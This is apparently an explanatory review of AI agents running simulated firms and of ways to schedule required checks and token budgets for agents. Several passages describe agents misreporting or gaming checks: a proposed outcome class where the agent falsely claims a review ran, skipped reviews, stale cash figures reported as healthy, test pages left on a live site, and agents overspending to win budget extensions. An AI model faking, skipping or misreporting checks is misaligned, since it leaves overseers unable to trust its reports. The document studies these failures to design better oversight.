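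An early example, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gave an agent one vending machine to run, and Vending-Bench 2 extended the task to a simulated year. Later tests involve larger firms. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduced EnterpriseArena, in which an agent manages a lending company's finances for 132 months. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has an agent run a start-up that sells software subscriptions, and *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has eight agents run rival firms in one market. Both simulations last 500 days.

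| Simulation | At the start | Recurring payments | When the firm fails | What the final score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | $500 | $2 a day for the machine | After ten days in a row without paying the fee | Cash and unsold stock |
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | $2 a day for the machine | After more than ten days in a row without paying | Bank balance only |
| EnterpriseArena | $15 million and 5,000 loans to customers | Running costs, new loans, interest and repayments on any debt | When cash falls below zero | Cash plus five times the last year's revenue, minus $5,000 per tool call |
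| CEO-Bench | $1 million | Computing capacity, support, development, advertising | When cash falls below zero | Cash only |
| CEO Arena | $500,000 and stock worth $16,000 | Marketing, development, support, capacity | When cash falls below zero | Cash plus stock at its liquidation value, minus the starting value |

Under the last three rules, a firm that is a dollar short fails at once, even if its customers are about to pay it thousands. The Vending-Bench rule is milder, because a firm with no cash has ten days to sell some inventory.

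### Vending machines

Some early failures had little to do with money. In its worst Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing and still had most of its $500. It had tried to restock the machine before its orders arrived. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the context window filled up.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 20 machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 days. The agent pays 4 yuan a day in rent for each machine, a small storage charge, and 35 yuan for each visit to restock a machine. The score counts unexpired stock at the price the agent paid. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting 40,000 yuan, but four of the five models earned less than a program that followed fixed rules.

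In these runs, a firm could own plenty of stock and still have none in its machines to sell. Claude Sonnet 5.5's machines were empty on a quarter of machine-days, even though its warehouse held suitable products. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 unsold. Because the score values stock at cost, the order left the firm's net assets unchanged that day, but it spent cash on goods that weren't selling.

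### Seeing the accounts or raising money

The lending company in EnterpriseArena can run short of cash while it is doing well. It starts with no debt, and its 5,000 loans average $10,000 each, so customers owe it about $50 million. A new loan uses cash immediately but brings in interest over time. In the year before the simulation begins, the firm lent $65.9 million and got back only $13.8 million of principal.

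Each month the agent can take one action, which is to close the books, ask for money or do nothing. It can also make up to 20 tool calls to check the cash balance, read past records, look at market data or run a forecast. The cash balance is a single number with no explanation, and the forecast's accuracy depends on the assumptions the agent supplies. Only closing the books produces an accurate income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement, but an agent that closes them can't ask for money until the following month.

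The agent can try to raise money by borrowing or selling shares. Borrowing is more likely to succeed but adds interest and repayments. Selling shares creates no new bills, but each successful sale cuts the next one's chance of success by a quarter. A successful request brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, after a delay of one to six months, each equally likely.

Suppose a firm will run out of cash in month 5 unless money arrives by month 4. A request in month 0 would bring money between months 1 and 6, which is soon enough in four of six cases. If the agent closes the books first and asks in month 1, the money would arrive between months 2 and 7, which is soon enough in three of six cases. Closing the books first therefore lowers the chance of rescue from 67% to 50%, even if investors always agree. But an agent that skips this step might ask for the wrong amount, or borrow when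 it can't afford the interest.

This conflict is much milder for a firm that builds up cash early. Two finance professionals played the same simulation and both survived to the end. They closed the books in 94.3% of months and asked for money in 3.4%, or four or five times in 11 years. They built up cash in the first 20 months, before conditions worsened, and on average their balance never fell below about $14 million.

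The models did far worse. Han and colleagues report that 16% of runs survived all 132 months. The survival rates they list for the 11 models average 19%, so the 16% figure apparently leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived half of its runs.

### How often agents closed the books before failing

The models closed the books in 0% to 28% of months. Five of them failed in every run, so their figures come only from firms that went on to fail. Multiplying each model's monthly rates by its average survival time gives approximate counts per run.

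| Model | Average survival | Times it closed the books | Times it asked for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43 months | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 50 months | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 months | 2.6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 43 months | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Mistral Small | 50 months | 10 | 1.8 |

The simulation was designed to allow only one action a month, but across all 11 models, the agents took no action in 81% of months on average. They therefore rarely had to choose between checking and fundraising.

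Closing the books also didn't guarantee survival. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, closed its books in 28% of months and survived four runs out of five. Claude Haiku 4.5 closed them almost as often but survived one run in five. Qwen3.5-397B never closed its books and also survived one in five. The simulation sets no deadline for closing the books, so these figures show how often agents make an optional check, not how they respond when a required one falls due.

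One of GPT-5.4's runs shows how late an agent can notice trouble. The firm's cash nearly ran out in month 34 but recovered to $15 million by month 52, and the agent then stopped checking it. In month 58, GPT-5.4 described cash as healthy at $6.3 million, but that was the previous month's figure, and the firm had $550,000. The balance fell below zero a month later.

Because funding arrived after a delay, the agent had to request it long before the danger was obvious. To be sure of receiving money by month 59, it had to ask by month 53, when the firm still had about $14 million. An alarm set at $5 million would have gone off in month 58, and money requested then would have arrived in time only if the delay was the shortest possible.

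### Were the failed lenders insolvent?

Han and colleagues don't report what the failed firms' loans were worth, so we can't tell from their data how many firms were insolvent, though some very likely weren't. Three models (Qwen3.5-397B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small) never borrowed in any run. In one of Qwen3.5-397B's failed runs, customers owed the firm $27.5 million in month 21. In month 33 it had $261,000 in cash and finally asked for money, which didn't arrive in time. Unless the loans had lost nearly all their value in about a year, the firm was worth far more than it owed. GLM-5 borrowed an average of $42.6 million per run, and its failed firms could have been solvent or insolvent.

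A second study shows that many such firms could have stayed open. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Graphs*, gave agents in EnterpriseArena step-by-step guidance based on a map of useful procedures. Survival rose from 44% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 6% to 34% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking for money during calm months was the behavior associated with survival in all four models they tested. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised nothing without guidance and an average of $9.4 million with it.

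In another experiment, software revised the guidance over ten rounds by comparing failed runs with successful ones. On 20 test runs, the number of surviving firms rose from 0 to 17. The biggest improvement during the revisions came when the guidance told the agent to check its cash and forecast how long it would last before deciding on funding. The starting cash and the economic crises were the same with and without guidance, so the unguided firms could have survived.

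That makes most of these failures look like liquidity failures, but only if one counts money that investors hadn't yet promised. Otherwise the outside funding was a rescue, like an unplanned extension of an agent's budget. A successful rescue also doesn't prove that a firm was solvent. In EnterpriseArena, the chance of selling shares depends on the stock market and the number of earlier sales, not on the firm's accounts, which real investors would check first. An insolvent firm could therefore raise money as easily as a sound one.

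Survival rates for individual models are also uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro survived 50% of runs in the original study and 6% without guidance in the second study.

### Firms with customers, firms with stock

CEO-Bench scores only the cash a business has at the end, so customers, product quality and computing capacity count only through the money they have already brought in. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, and many runs ended in bankruptcy. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had any run that finished with more than the starting $1 million. A program that followed fixed rules and used no language model beat every model.

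Chen and colleagues list no category of action for borrowing money or selling shares, so a bankrupt start-up's main debt is its overdraft. Suppose it is $2,000 overdrawn and has 300 subscribers who will each pay $20 next week. If serving them costs less than $4,000, the firm is worth more than it owes, but the simulation has already closed it. The published results show cash over time but don't put a value on bankrupt firms' customers, so we can't tell from them how many of these firms were worth more than they owed.

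The score can also be high for a firm with no future. Claude Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base and a cash reserve, then became more passive and lost all its customers partway through the simulation. The firm was liquid because it had cash, so it counts as a success on a score based only on cash.

CEO Arena comes closer to measuring solvency because it also values stock, including the stock of bankrupt firms. Of 216 firms in its main tests, 16 went bankrupt and 145 finished with less than they started with, so at least 129 lost value without running out of cash. Those firms weren't necessarily insolvent, since a firm that starts with $516,000 and scores −$300,000 still has $216,000.

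The same calculation would show whether a bankrupt firm was solvent. The simulation has no loans, so the firm owes only its overdraft. If it is $1,000 overdrawn and holds stock worth $20,000, it is worth $19,000 and scores −$497,000. Without the stock it would score −$517,000. Any bankrupt firm with a score above −$516,000 therefore had assets worth more than it owed, at least at liquidation prices. The main results average bankrupt and surviving firms together, so they don't show how many bankrupt firms were solvent. The researchers' full data contain all 216 outcomes and could provide that count.

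Bankruptcies and losses also followed different patterns. Doubao Seed 1.8 went bankrupt in 9 of 24 runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash never did, although it lost about $120,000 on average. The fixed-rule program lost $47,000 on average, never went bankrupt and ranked ahead of five of the eight models. GPT-6 Astra did best, gaining $117,000 on average.

Yan and colleagues also limit each agent to 32 replies, 131,072 tokens and an hour per simulated week to make and submit its decisions. After 28 replies, or three quarters of the tokens or time, the software blocks further searches of the company's records and allows at most four more replies, which works like a reserve for submitting. If the agent still fails to submit, it loses that week's changes and the firm's previous daily spending continues. An agent that runs out of tokens could therefore be unable to stop the firm from running out of cash. The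 tests don't include the same agents without the reserve, so they don't show how much it helps.

### AI agents as depositors and lenders

In another set of simulations, agents decide whether to keep their money in a firm that someone else runs. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven models as depositors in a bank and as lenders to a company. Each model played each game five times. The bank failed in 27 of 35 runs (77%) and the company in 29 of 35 (83%).

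The rules distinguish two kinds of failure. A firm fails on liquidity if it can't pay someone who asks for money, even after selling everything it owns. It fails on solvency if, at the end of a round, its cash and the future value of its assets come to less than it has promised to pay. Fu and colleagues don't report how many failures were of each kind, but their rules are precise enough for a reader to work out most of the answer.

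The bank starts with 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of assets that will each pay 1.131. It owes 15 units of deposits and has promised to pay 1.114 on each. If nobody withdraws, it is solvent:

$$1.125 + 15.075 \times 1.131 = 18.18 > 15 \times 1.114 = 16.71$$

The bank pays the first withdrawals from cash, then has to sell assets early for 0.85 each. To pay out 1 unit, it sells assets that would later have paid $1.131/0.85 = 1.33$ and no longer owes 1.114, so it loses about 0.22 on each unit it pays out this way. A run can therefore make a solvent bank insolvent, which happens here once withdrawals exceed 8.48 units.

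A bank runs out of assets to sell only after 13.94 units of withdrawals. It handles at most 3.75 units per round, so total withdrawals can't rise from below 8.48 to above 13.94 in one round, and the bank always fails the end-of-round insolvency test before it runs out of assets to sell. All 27 bank failures were therefore insolvencies, though every one of those banks had been solvent before the withdrawals began.

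Even so, some of these banks could have repaid every deposit. Suppose depositors have withdrawn 9 units. The bank's remaining assets will pay 6.57. That covers the 6 units still on deposit but not the 6.68 promised on them, so the bank is insolvent only because it can't pay all the promised interest. The simulation then closes it and sells the assets early for 4.94, so the remaining depositors get back 82% of their money.

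The company in the other game is even more fragile. It has 0.2 units of cash and assets that will pay 9.5, mostly in the last two of seven rounds. It owes eight lenders about 1.15 each by the end, or 9.19 in total, and can sell assets early for only 70% of their value. If the two lenders whose loans come due in the first round both want to be repaid, the company has to sell assets worth 2.63. It then has assets worth 6.87 but owes the other six lenders 6.89, so it is insolvent after one round.

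In 26 of the 29 failures, the company failed before any of its assets had matured. Too few loans had come due by then to exhaust everything it could sell, so these 26 failures were also insolvencies. The paper doesn't show whether the other three were failures of liquidity or of solvency.

The high failure rates partly reflect how the agents made their choices. Each depositor stated a probability of withdrawing, and the software drew the decision at random. If every depositor stated just 7% in every round, withdrawals would average 8.7 units over the bank's 12 rounds, enough to ruin it. The instructions also suggested that heavy withdrawals might be a sign of risk. Agents that had to answer yes or no might have kept more banks open.

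### Promises to wait

Some versions of the games let depositors and lenders promise not to withdraw their money, and the software enforced the promise. When depositors could form a coalition bound by such a promise, bank failures fell from 77% to 26%. When a company could ask its lenders to sign an agreement to wait without compensation, company failures fell from 83% to 37%. The promises changed the time at which depositors and lenders could claim their money, but not the amount they were owed.

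Letting the bank or the company offer money for promises worked less well, and 46% of banks and 49% of companies still failed. The offers added to what the firm owed, which brought it closer to insolvency.

A larger financial cushion helped less than the coalition did. Fu and colleagues tested four of the models with a richer bank, whose assets would exceed what it had promised to pay by 2.58 units if nobody withdrew. It survived 3 of 20 runs when depositors had no way to make promises. A poorer bank, with a cushion of 0.70 and a worse price for early sales, survived 15 of 20 when depositors could form a coalition.

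Of these business simulations, this one comes closest to changing due dates while keeping the total owed the same. But the coalition also told its members how much money others had committed, and it could announce the total to everyone else. Some depositors may have stayed because of this information, which would have helped the bank even without a binding promise.

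## Testing for a timing effect and scheduling the checks

Studies of agents' checks, like the bank simulation, usually change more than the timing. No published experiment seems to have moved the due date of a required check without also changing the total resources it requires, but three comparisons come close.

The first is Zhang and colleagues' test of completion gates that can also fire early, once 80% of the time limit has passed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, only 50% to 93% of runs reached a gate at the end, depending on the model and the gate. The strictest gate told the agent that its work was incomplete, whether or not it was. Letting this gate fire early raised its average benefit from 2.1 to 6.0 percentage points. The two models that had reached the end gate in fewer than 60% of runs gained 14.3 and 4.8 points from the earlier trigger, while the other five gained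 1.7 on average. We would expect this pattern if some runs missed the gate because they ran out of time. A milder gate did not show the same pattern. Kimi K2.7 Code reached it in only half of its runs but did 2.3 points worse with the earlier trigger.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of spending about 14 cents per run on review. Either four models reviewed the finished work at the same time, or one reviewer looked at it in up to four successive rounds. Accuracy was almost equal, at 65.8% and 66.1%, but the successive rounds raised the total cost from 62 to 77 cents because the agent resumed its repairs after each one. Every review came after the agent had first handed in its work, so the comparison does not test earlier checks.

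In the third comparison, *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents in which one agent in five supplied false information. A separate auditor inspected 40% of the eligible outputs. When the software picked outputs at random, the teams answered 82% of reasoning questions correctly. When it favored agents that had gone unchecked for longest and outputs that fed into the most later work, they answered 86% correctly with about the same number of tokens. However, the auditor always carried out its checks, whereas an agent short of tokens might skip them, so the result only concerns what well-placed checks catch.

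### An experiment that moves only the due date

A cleaner experiment could give an agent a feature to write in four parts and one required review. The review would cover the existing program that the feature builds on, so the material would be the same whenever the review ran. That program would contain no faults, so the review would never lead to repairs. Software would run the review when the agent asked for it and deduct exactly 19,000 tokens. Pilot runs without a token cap would show how many tokens the feature needs. Suppose the successful run with the lowest token use takes 70,000. The feature and the review together would then need 89,000.

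The review would be due before the agent writes any code, after the last part of the feature, or in four instalments of 4,750 tokens, one after each part. Each schedule would run with budgets of 80,000, 100,000 and 140,000 tokens, which makes nine combinations. No known plan fits 80,000 tokens, while 140,000 leaves plenty to spare. The 100,000-token budget is the main test of the timing hypothesis, because the job fits but the agent can waste only 11,000 tokens.

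A tenth arm would have a late review, a budget of 100,000 tokens and an extra 19,000 that the agent can use only for the review. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a checking system that already makes a small grant of this kind. When its agent reaches a limit, it gets one extra turn, which it can use only to write up evidence it has already verified. In the experiment, the agent should learn of the extra tokens only when the review falls due. Otherwise it might spend more on the feature because it knows that tokens are set aside for the review.

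The instructions should state the due date in neutral words, because Jiang and Tang found that urgent wording can itself lead to shortcuts. The agent should see an accurate count of its remaining tokens, and no gate should stop it from handing in unreviewed work. Each run would then have one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | Did the review run? | Agent's final message |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | Yes, by the due date | Any |
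| Skipped | No | Doesn't mention the review |
| Faked | No | Claims that the review ran |
| Reported as missed | No | Admits that the review didn't run |
| Cut off | No | None, because the run reached a hard stop |

An honest report should be a separate category because it gives the operator a chance to act. In *VerifierBench*, agents in eight runs acknowledged in their final responses that their self-tests had never fully passed. Their programs then rejected all 72 solutions they should have accepted.

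The researchers would also have to test the feature, because an early review date can lead an agent to complete the review but leave the code unfinished. A full success requires both a working feature and a completed review.

| Why agents miss late reviews | Effect of an earlier review | Effect of a larger budget | Effect of the review-only grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| They overspend on a feasible job | More full successes | Fewer missed reviews, unless they waste the extra too | They complete the review |
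| The job doesn't fit the budget | Reviews completed but features unfinished | More full successes on every date | They complete the review |
| They have little to lose near the end | Fewer skipped or faked reviews, even with 140,000 tokens | Little change | They still skip or fake it |
| They ignore the rule | Little change | Little change | They still skip or fake it |

The grant shows whether the agent was short, but it can't distinguish a liquidity failure from a solvency failure because it covers either kind of shortage. Moving the date while keeping the budget fixed then shows whether the shortage came from timing.

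Both causes would probably contribute to real results. Suppose agents with 100,000 tokens miss 30% of late reviews, but 8% when they get the grant. Shortages then account for 22 of the 30 points. If an early review raises full successes by 10 points, timing explains about 10 of the 22, and the other 12 probably come from jobs that were too big for that agent. A similar gain from early reviews at 140,000 tokens would weaken this interpretation, because few agents should run short with that budget.

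A follow-up could deliver the 100,000 tokens in ten equal parts. An agent would then have only 10,000 tokens when an early review fell due, which is too few for the review, but it would have enough for a late one. If liquidity matters, the early date should now be the worse one. Explanations based on disregard for the rule or having little to lose do not predict this reversal.

### How many runs it would take

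Suppose agents skip 30% of late reviews and 20% of early ones. Researchers usually want a test that wrongly reports a difference only 5% of the time when none exists, and that detects a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. For two equally large groups with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an average rate of $\bar p$, the standard formula for the runs needed in each group is

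$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.960 for the 5% level and $z_\beta$ is 0.8416 for 80% power. With an average rate of 25%, this gives

$$n = \frac{(1.960 \times 0.6124 + 0.8416 \times 0.6083)^2}{0.10^2} \approx 293.2$$

so each arm needs 294 runs. All ten arms would need 2,940 runs and at most about 317 million tokens. Detecting a smaller fall, from 30% to 25%, would take 1,251 runs per arm.

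A sample of 294 runs per arm is enough for only one comparison. Testing both the early review and the instalments against the late review, at a stricter 2.5% significance level for each, would take 356 runs per arm. Testing whether the effect of timing is 10 points smaller with a large budget than with a small one would take roughly twice as many runs per arm as testing for a simple 10-point difference.

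The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Ten runs on the same programming task tend to succeed or fail together, so 294 runs on 30 tasks contain less information than 294 runs on different tasks. Using 294 tasks, each run once in every arm, would be better.

Operators have to schedule checks before anyone runs such an experiment. They can choose among five arrangements, each protecting against a different kind of failure.

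### A reserve

To set up a reserve, the operator estimates how much of the working budget the check will use and removes that amount before the agent's first step. The software releases the reserve only for the check.

The software has to reserve the tokens, not just confirm that they exist. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes a preflight test from a reservation. A preflight test rejects an operation that exceeds the available budget but sets no tokens aside. An agent with 100,000 tokens would pass a preflight test for a 19,000-token review at the start, yet could still have only 3,000 left when the review came due.

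A reserve needs to cover the check and still leave enough money for the work. In Khan's tests, the simplest estimator was so cautious that it reserved 4 to 6 times what calls to a model actually cost. The average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls with very high estimates raised the average. With a reserve of 6 times the actual cost, a company running 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would tie up $3,000 to spend $500.

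Reserving four times what a 19,000-token review actually uses would tie up 76,000 of the agent's 100,000 tokens and leave only 24,000 for a feature that needs 70,000. A job that otherwise fits its budget would no longer fit. Khan's estimator releases the excess after each call, but a reserve for a final check lasts until the end of the run.

An estimator that learns from earlier calls lowered the median estimate to 2.1 times the actual cost without adding delay. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand brought it close to the actual cost, but added about one to two seconds per call. Neither method reliably covers models whose providers bill for hidden reasoning, because the software can't cap the length of that reasoning in the same way.

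Reserves get harder to protect when an agent hands parts of its job to sub-agents. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan first set aside 10% to 15% of the total budget $B$ and then divide the rest according to how hard each sub-agent's task looks. A sub-agent $j$ with difficulty weight $\omega_j$ receives

$$b_j = \frac{\omega_j}{\sum_k \omega_k}\,(B - B_{reserve})$$

They also allow an equal split when nobody knows the difficulty, or a negotiated split in which sub-agents make requests and a coordinator limits those requests. Whatever a sub-agent doesn't use returns to a shared pool.

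With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and weights of 3, 2 and 1, the three sub-agents receive 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the first finishes with 10,000 left over, the reserve grows to 20,000, just enough for a 19,000-token review. But Ye and Tan intend the reserve for coordination and unexpected token use, so another sub-agent could use it first. An operator who wants to protect the review has to set aside 19,000 tokens for it, separate from the reserve, before dividing the budget.

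In 50 trials with a researcher, an analyst and a report writer, the sub-agents' allowances never added up to more than the total of 100,000 tokens. Yet one of these sub-agents used 56,000 tokens against an allowance of 40,000, an overrun that would have exhausted even a 15% reserve.

Tight limits may also lower quality. In another experiment, Ye and Tan compared coding agents that had a 50,000-token cap and at most three attempts with agents that had no token cap and up to six attempts. With the tighter limits, average use fell by 90%, to about 3,500 tokens, and the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The drop in problems solved could be due to chance, but with only 70 problems the experiment couldn't rule out a real loss. Average use was far below the cap, so the limit on attempts and the visible budget probably caused most of the reduction in token use.

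Software bugs can also undermine the division. *Concordat* (2026), a programming library for agents, subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget so that the two agents can't spend the same tokens. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent that gave a sub-agent −5,000 tokens would have gained 5,000.

### Instalments

With instalments, the agent completes part of the work, checks it, repairs any faults and moves on. No single check is large, and the agent finds mistakes before much later work depends on them. But the agent must repeat the same setup for every check, such as loading the instructions and starting the tests.

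Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out how often to check when each check has a fixed price. A job has $n$ steps, each of which goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The agent checks after every $k$ steps and redoes the whole segment if it finds an error. A check costs as much as $c$ calls to the model. Each attempt at a segment then costs $k + c$ calls and succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, so the expected cost of the job is

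$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k}\,(k+c)\,(1-\varepsilon)^{-k}$$

Zhao and colleagues tested this on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, which the model got wrong 4.9% of the time. Their formula gives these approximate costs, in model calls:

| Steps between checks | Check costs 1 call | Check costs 4 calls | Check costs 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 84 | 286 |
| 4 | 24 | 39 | 98 |
| 8 | 27 | 36 | 72 |
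| 16 (end only) | 38 | 45 | 71 |

The measured cheapest interval matched the predicted one at all three prices. The more a check costs, the less often it should be run. If a check has no fixed cost and its price grows with the amount of work it covers, checking every step is best.

The schedule can also determine whether a job fits its budget. When a check uses 4 calls, a budget of 40 calls is enough for the average job with checks every four or eight steps, but not with a check after every step or only at the end. This differs from a pure timing effect because the schedule changes the total number of calls. The experiment used a program that recognized every error, whereas real reviews miss some errors and raise false alarms.

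Wang and colleagues measured both problems. As the share of outputs their auditor inspected rose from 20% to 100%, accuracy on the reasoning questions rose from 76% to 89%. The number of tokens used to redo faulty work fell by two thirds, but the audits used so many that total token use rose by 64%. On runs where nothing was wrong, the false alarm rate rose from zero to 12%.

Equal spacing makes little sense when some steps are riskier than others or when a person has to do the checking. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) presents a method for choosing when a user should confirm an agent's work. It starts from a required check at the end and works backwards, choosing the earlier checks that minimize the user's total time, including the time to find and correct mistakes.

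### An early check

The operator can instead require the whole check before the agent starts optional work, or before it starts the job at all. The check then comes out of the agent's budget while most of it is left, so a later hard stop can't prevent the check.

The drawback of checking early is that the work is unfinished. Even a review of finished work can miss the final version. In the standard version of Zhang and colleagues' independent review, the agent fixes the problems the reviewer found, and the software accepts the result without another review. A short final check of only what changed since the early one would help, but the agent needs tokens for that too.

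A check can also damage the work. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, an early gate prompted an agent to test a website it had set up. The agent published test pages to the live site, left them there and failed the task.

Another problem with early approvals is that circumstances change between the approval and the action. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes permissions that expire. In its example, an agent may read files for up to 60 minutes and change them for up to 20. Under those limits, someone who approved a change at the start of a two-hour job would have to approve it again if the agent had not made it within 20 minutes.

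In their proposal, holding permissions also uses up a separate budget, so the agent has a reason to ask late. An agent that reads the code first and requests permission to change it only after finding the fault uses 93 units. An agent that requests both permissions for 20 minutes at the start uses 240. The best time to ask for approval is therefore shortly before the action, even if an early review is best for the token budget.

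### A check triggered by risk

In this arrangement, software scores each action the agent proposes and triggers a check only when the score suggests a problem. Routine steps proceed with little added overhead.

*SWE-VERIFIER* uses a small model to score a coding agent's next action. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best. The agent had to propose alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. The share of tasks solved rose from 75.5% to 77.2% for one agent and from 72.6% to 74.3% for another, while costs rose by 9% and 13%, not counting the small model itself. Both gains of 1.7 percentage points are modest, since repeated runs of the same setup often differed by about a point. The savings over checking every step are clearer, since that more than doubled the cost.

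Checks at fixed intervals did worse in several studies. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks triggered by events with checks every few steps. On web tasks that took about ten steps, the fixed checks cost more and led to notably lower accuracy, probably because they often came too early or too late. *JOVE* (2026) chose which steps to check by how much information each check was expected to provide, and answered 7 percentage points more questions correctly than the best random schedule on the same budget.

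In a preliminary study for *SWE-VERIFIER*, checking only while the agent was wrapping up worked about as well as checking every step and used far fewer resources. That timing is a problem for an agent on a fixed budget, which has the least left at the end. Risk-triggered checks are also hard to budget for because their number isn't known in advance, so they work best when part of the budget is held in reserve.

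The more serious danger is that an agent will overlook a risk because it doesn't look like one. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, agents could verify only two records from memory before making a decision. They checked a record's source in about 20% of cases when the record stated a limit as settled fact, compared with about 70% when it left the limit out. If the limit had since changed, about three in four decisions followed the old one. An agent that chooses what to check by what looks risky could use all its checks on the wrong records, so some checks should be triggered at random or by fixed rules.

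### An extension on request

Finally, the operator can let an agent stop when it runs short of tokens, report the remaining work and request more tokens. This requires no reserve, and an unexpected shortfall doesn't have to end the run. However, someone has to answer the request and decide whether the job is worth continuing.

Central banks face the same decision. Walter Bagehot's classic rule, from *Lombard Street* (1873), is that in a panic the central bank should lend freely, at a high interest rate, to anyone who can offer good security. Economists usually summarize this as lending to firms that are solvent but illiquid. The high rate discourages borrowers who could manage without help. The security protects the lender, which rarely has time to work out whether the borrower is solvent.

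An agent's finished work could serve as collateral. If the feature passes its tests and only the 19,000-token review remains, the operator knows roughly how many tokens the rescue will take and what it will achieve. A half-written feature is much harder to judge. The same job can take twice as many tokens in one run as in another, and the agent's own forecast is a poor guide, since the models that Lin and colleagues tested recognized failing runs late. An agent that asks for 20,000 tokens, and then for another 20,000, might need 40,000 in total or 400,000. *Agent in a Bottle* found that even removing the limit doesn't rescue every job.

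It therefore makes sense to grant extensions more readily for checks than for unfinished work. Parkinson and colleagues propose suitable rules, though they wrote them for permissions and haven't tested them on real agents. The extra credit covers only the requests the owner approved, applies only to the same task and expires with the permission. The message to the owner should draw on the system's own records, because an attacker who controls the agent could write a persuasive request.

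They also have an equivalent of Bagehot's high rate. Each request makes further requests more expensive, and the effect halves every 30 minutes. In their simulated attack, an agent asks to read one private code collection after another. By the eighth request, the price is about triple the normal one. The agent can't afford the ninth, so the software combines it with the next 21 requests into one question for the owner, who can easily see that something is wrong.

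Extensions can encourage the overspending that makes them necessary. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for the position of state-owned firms that expected the government to cover their losses and so had less reason to control their costs. Suppose an agent gains 2 units of reward by polishing its work until it can't afford the review, and loses 10 if the operator then refuses an extension. If the operator grants a share $q$ of requests, polishing gains the agent

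$$2 - 10(1-q)$$

on average, which is positive whenever the operator grants more than 80% of requests. Claude Code's users accept more than 90% of its requests for permission. If operators were as generous with tokens, overspending would pay.

An agent that keeps nothing from one task to the next may not respond to such incentives during a run. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent does not fear audits, so the software has to enforce its budget. The incentive could still work through training. If developers reward a model for runs that succeeded only because of an extension, the model may learn to exceed its budget and ask for more. Scoring those runs as over budget, even when the review passes, would remove that reward. The score should still favor an agent that asks for an extension over one that fakes the review.
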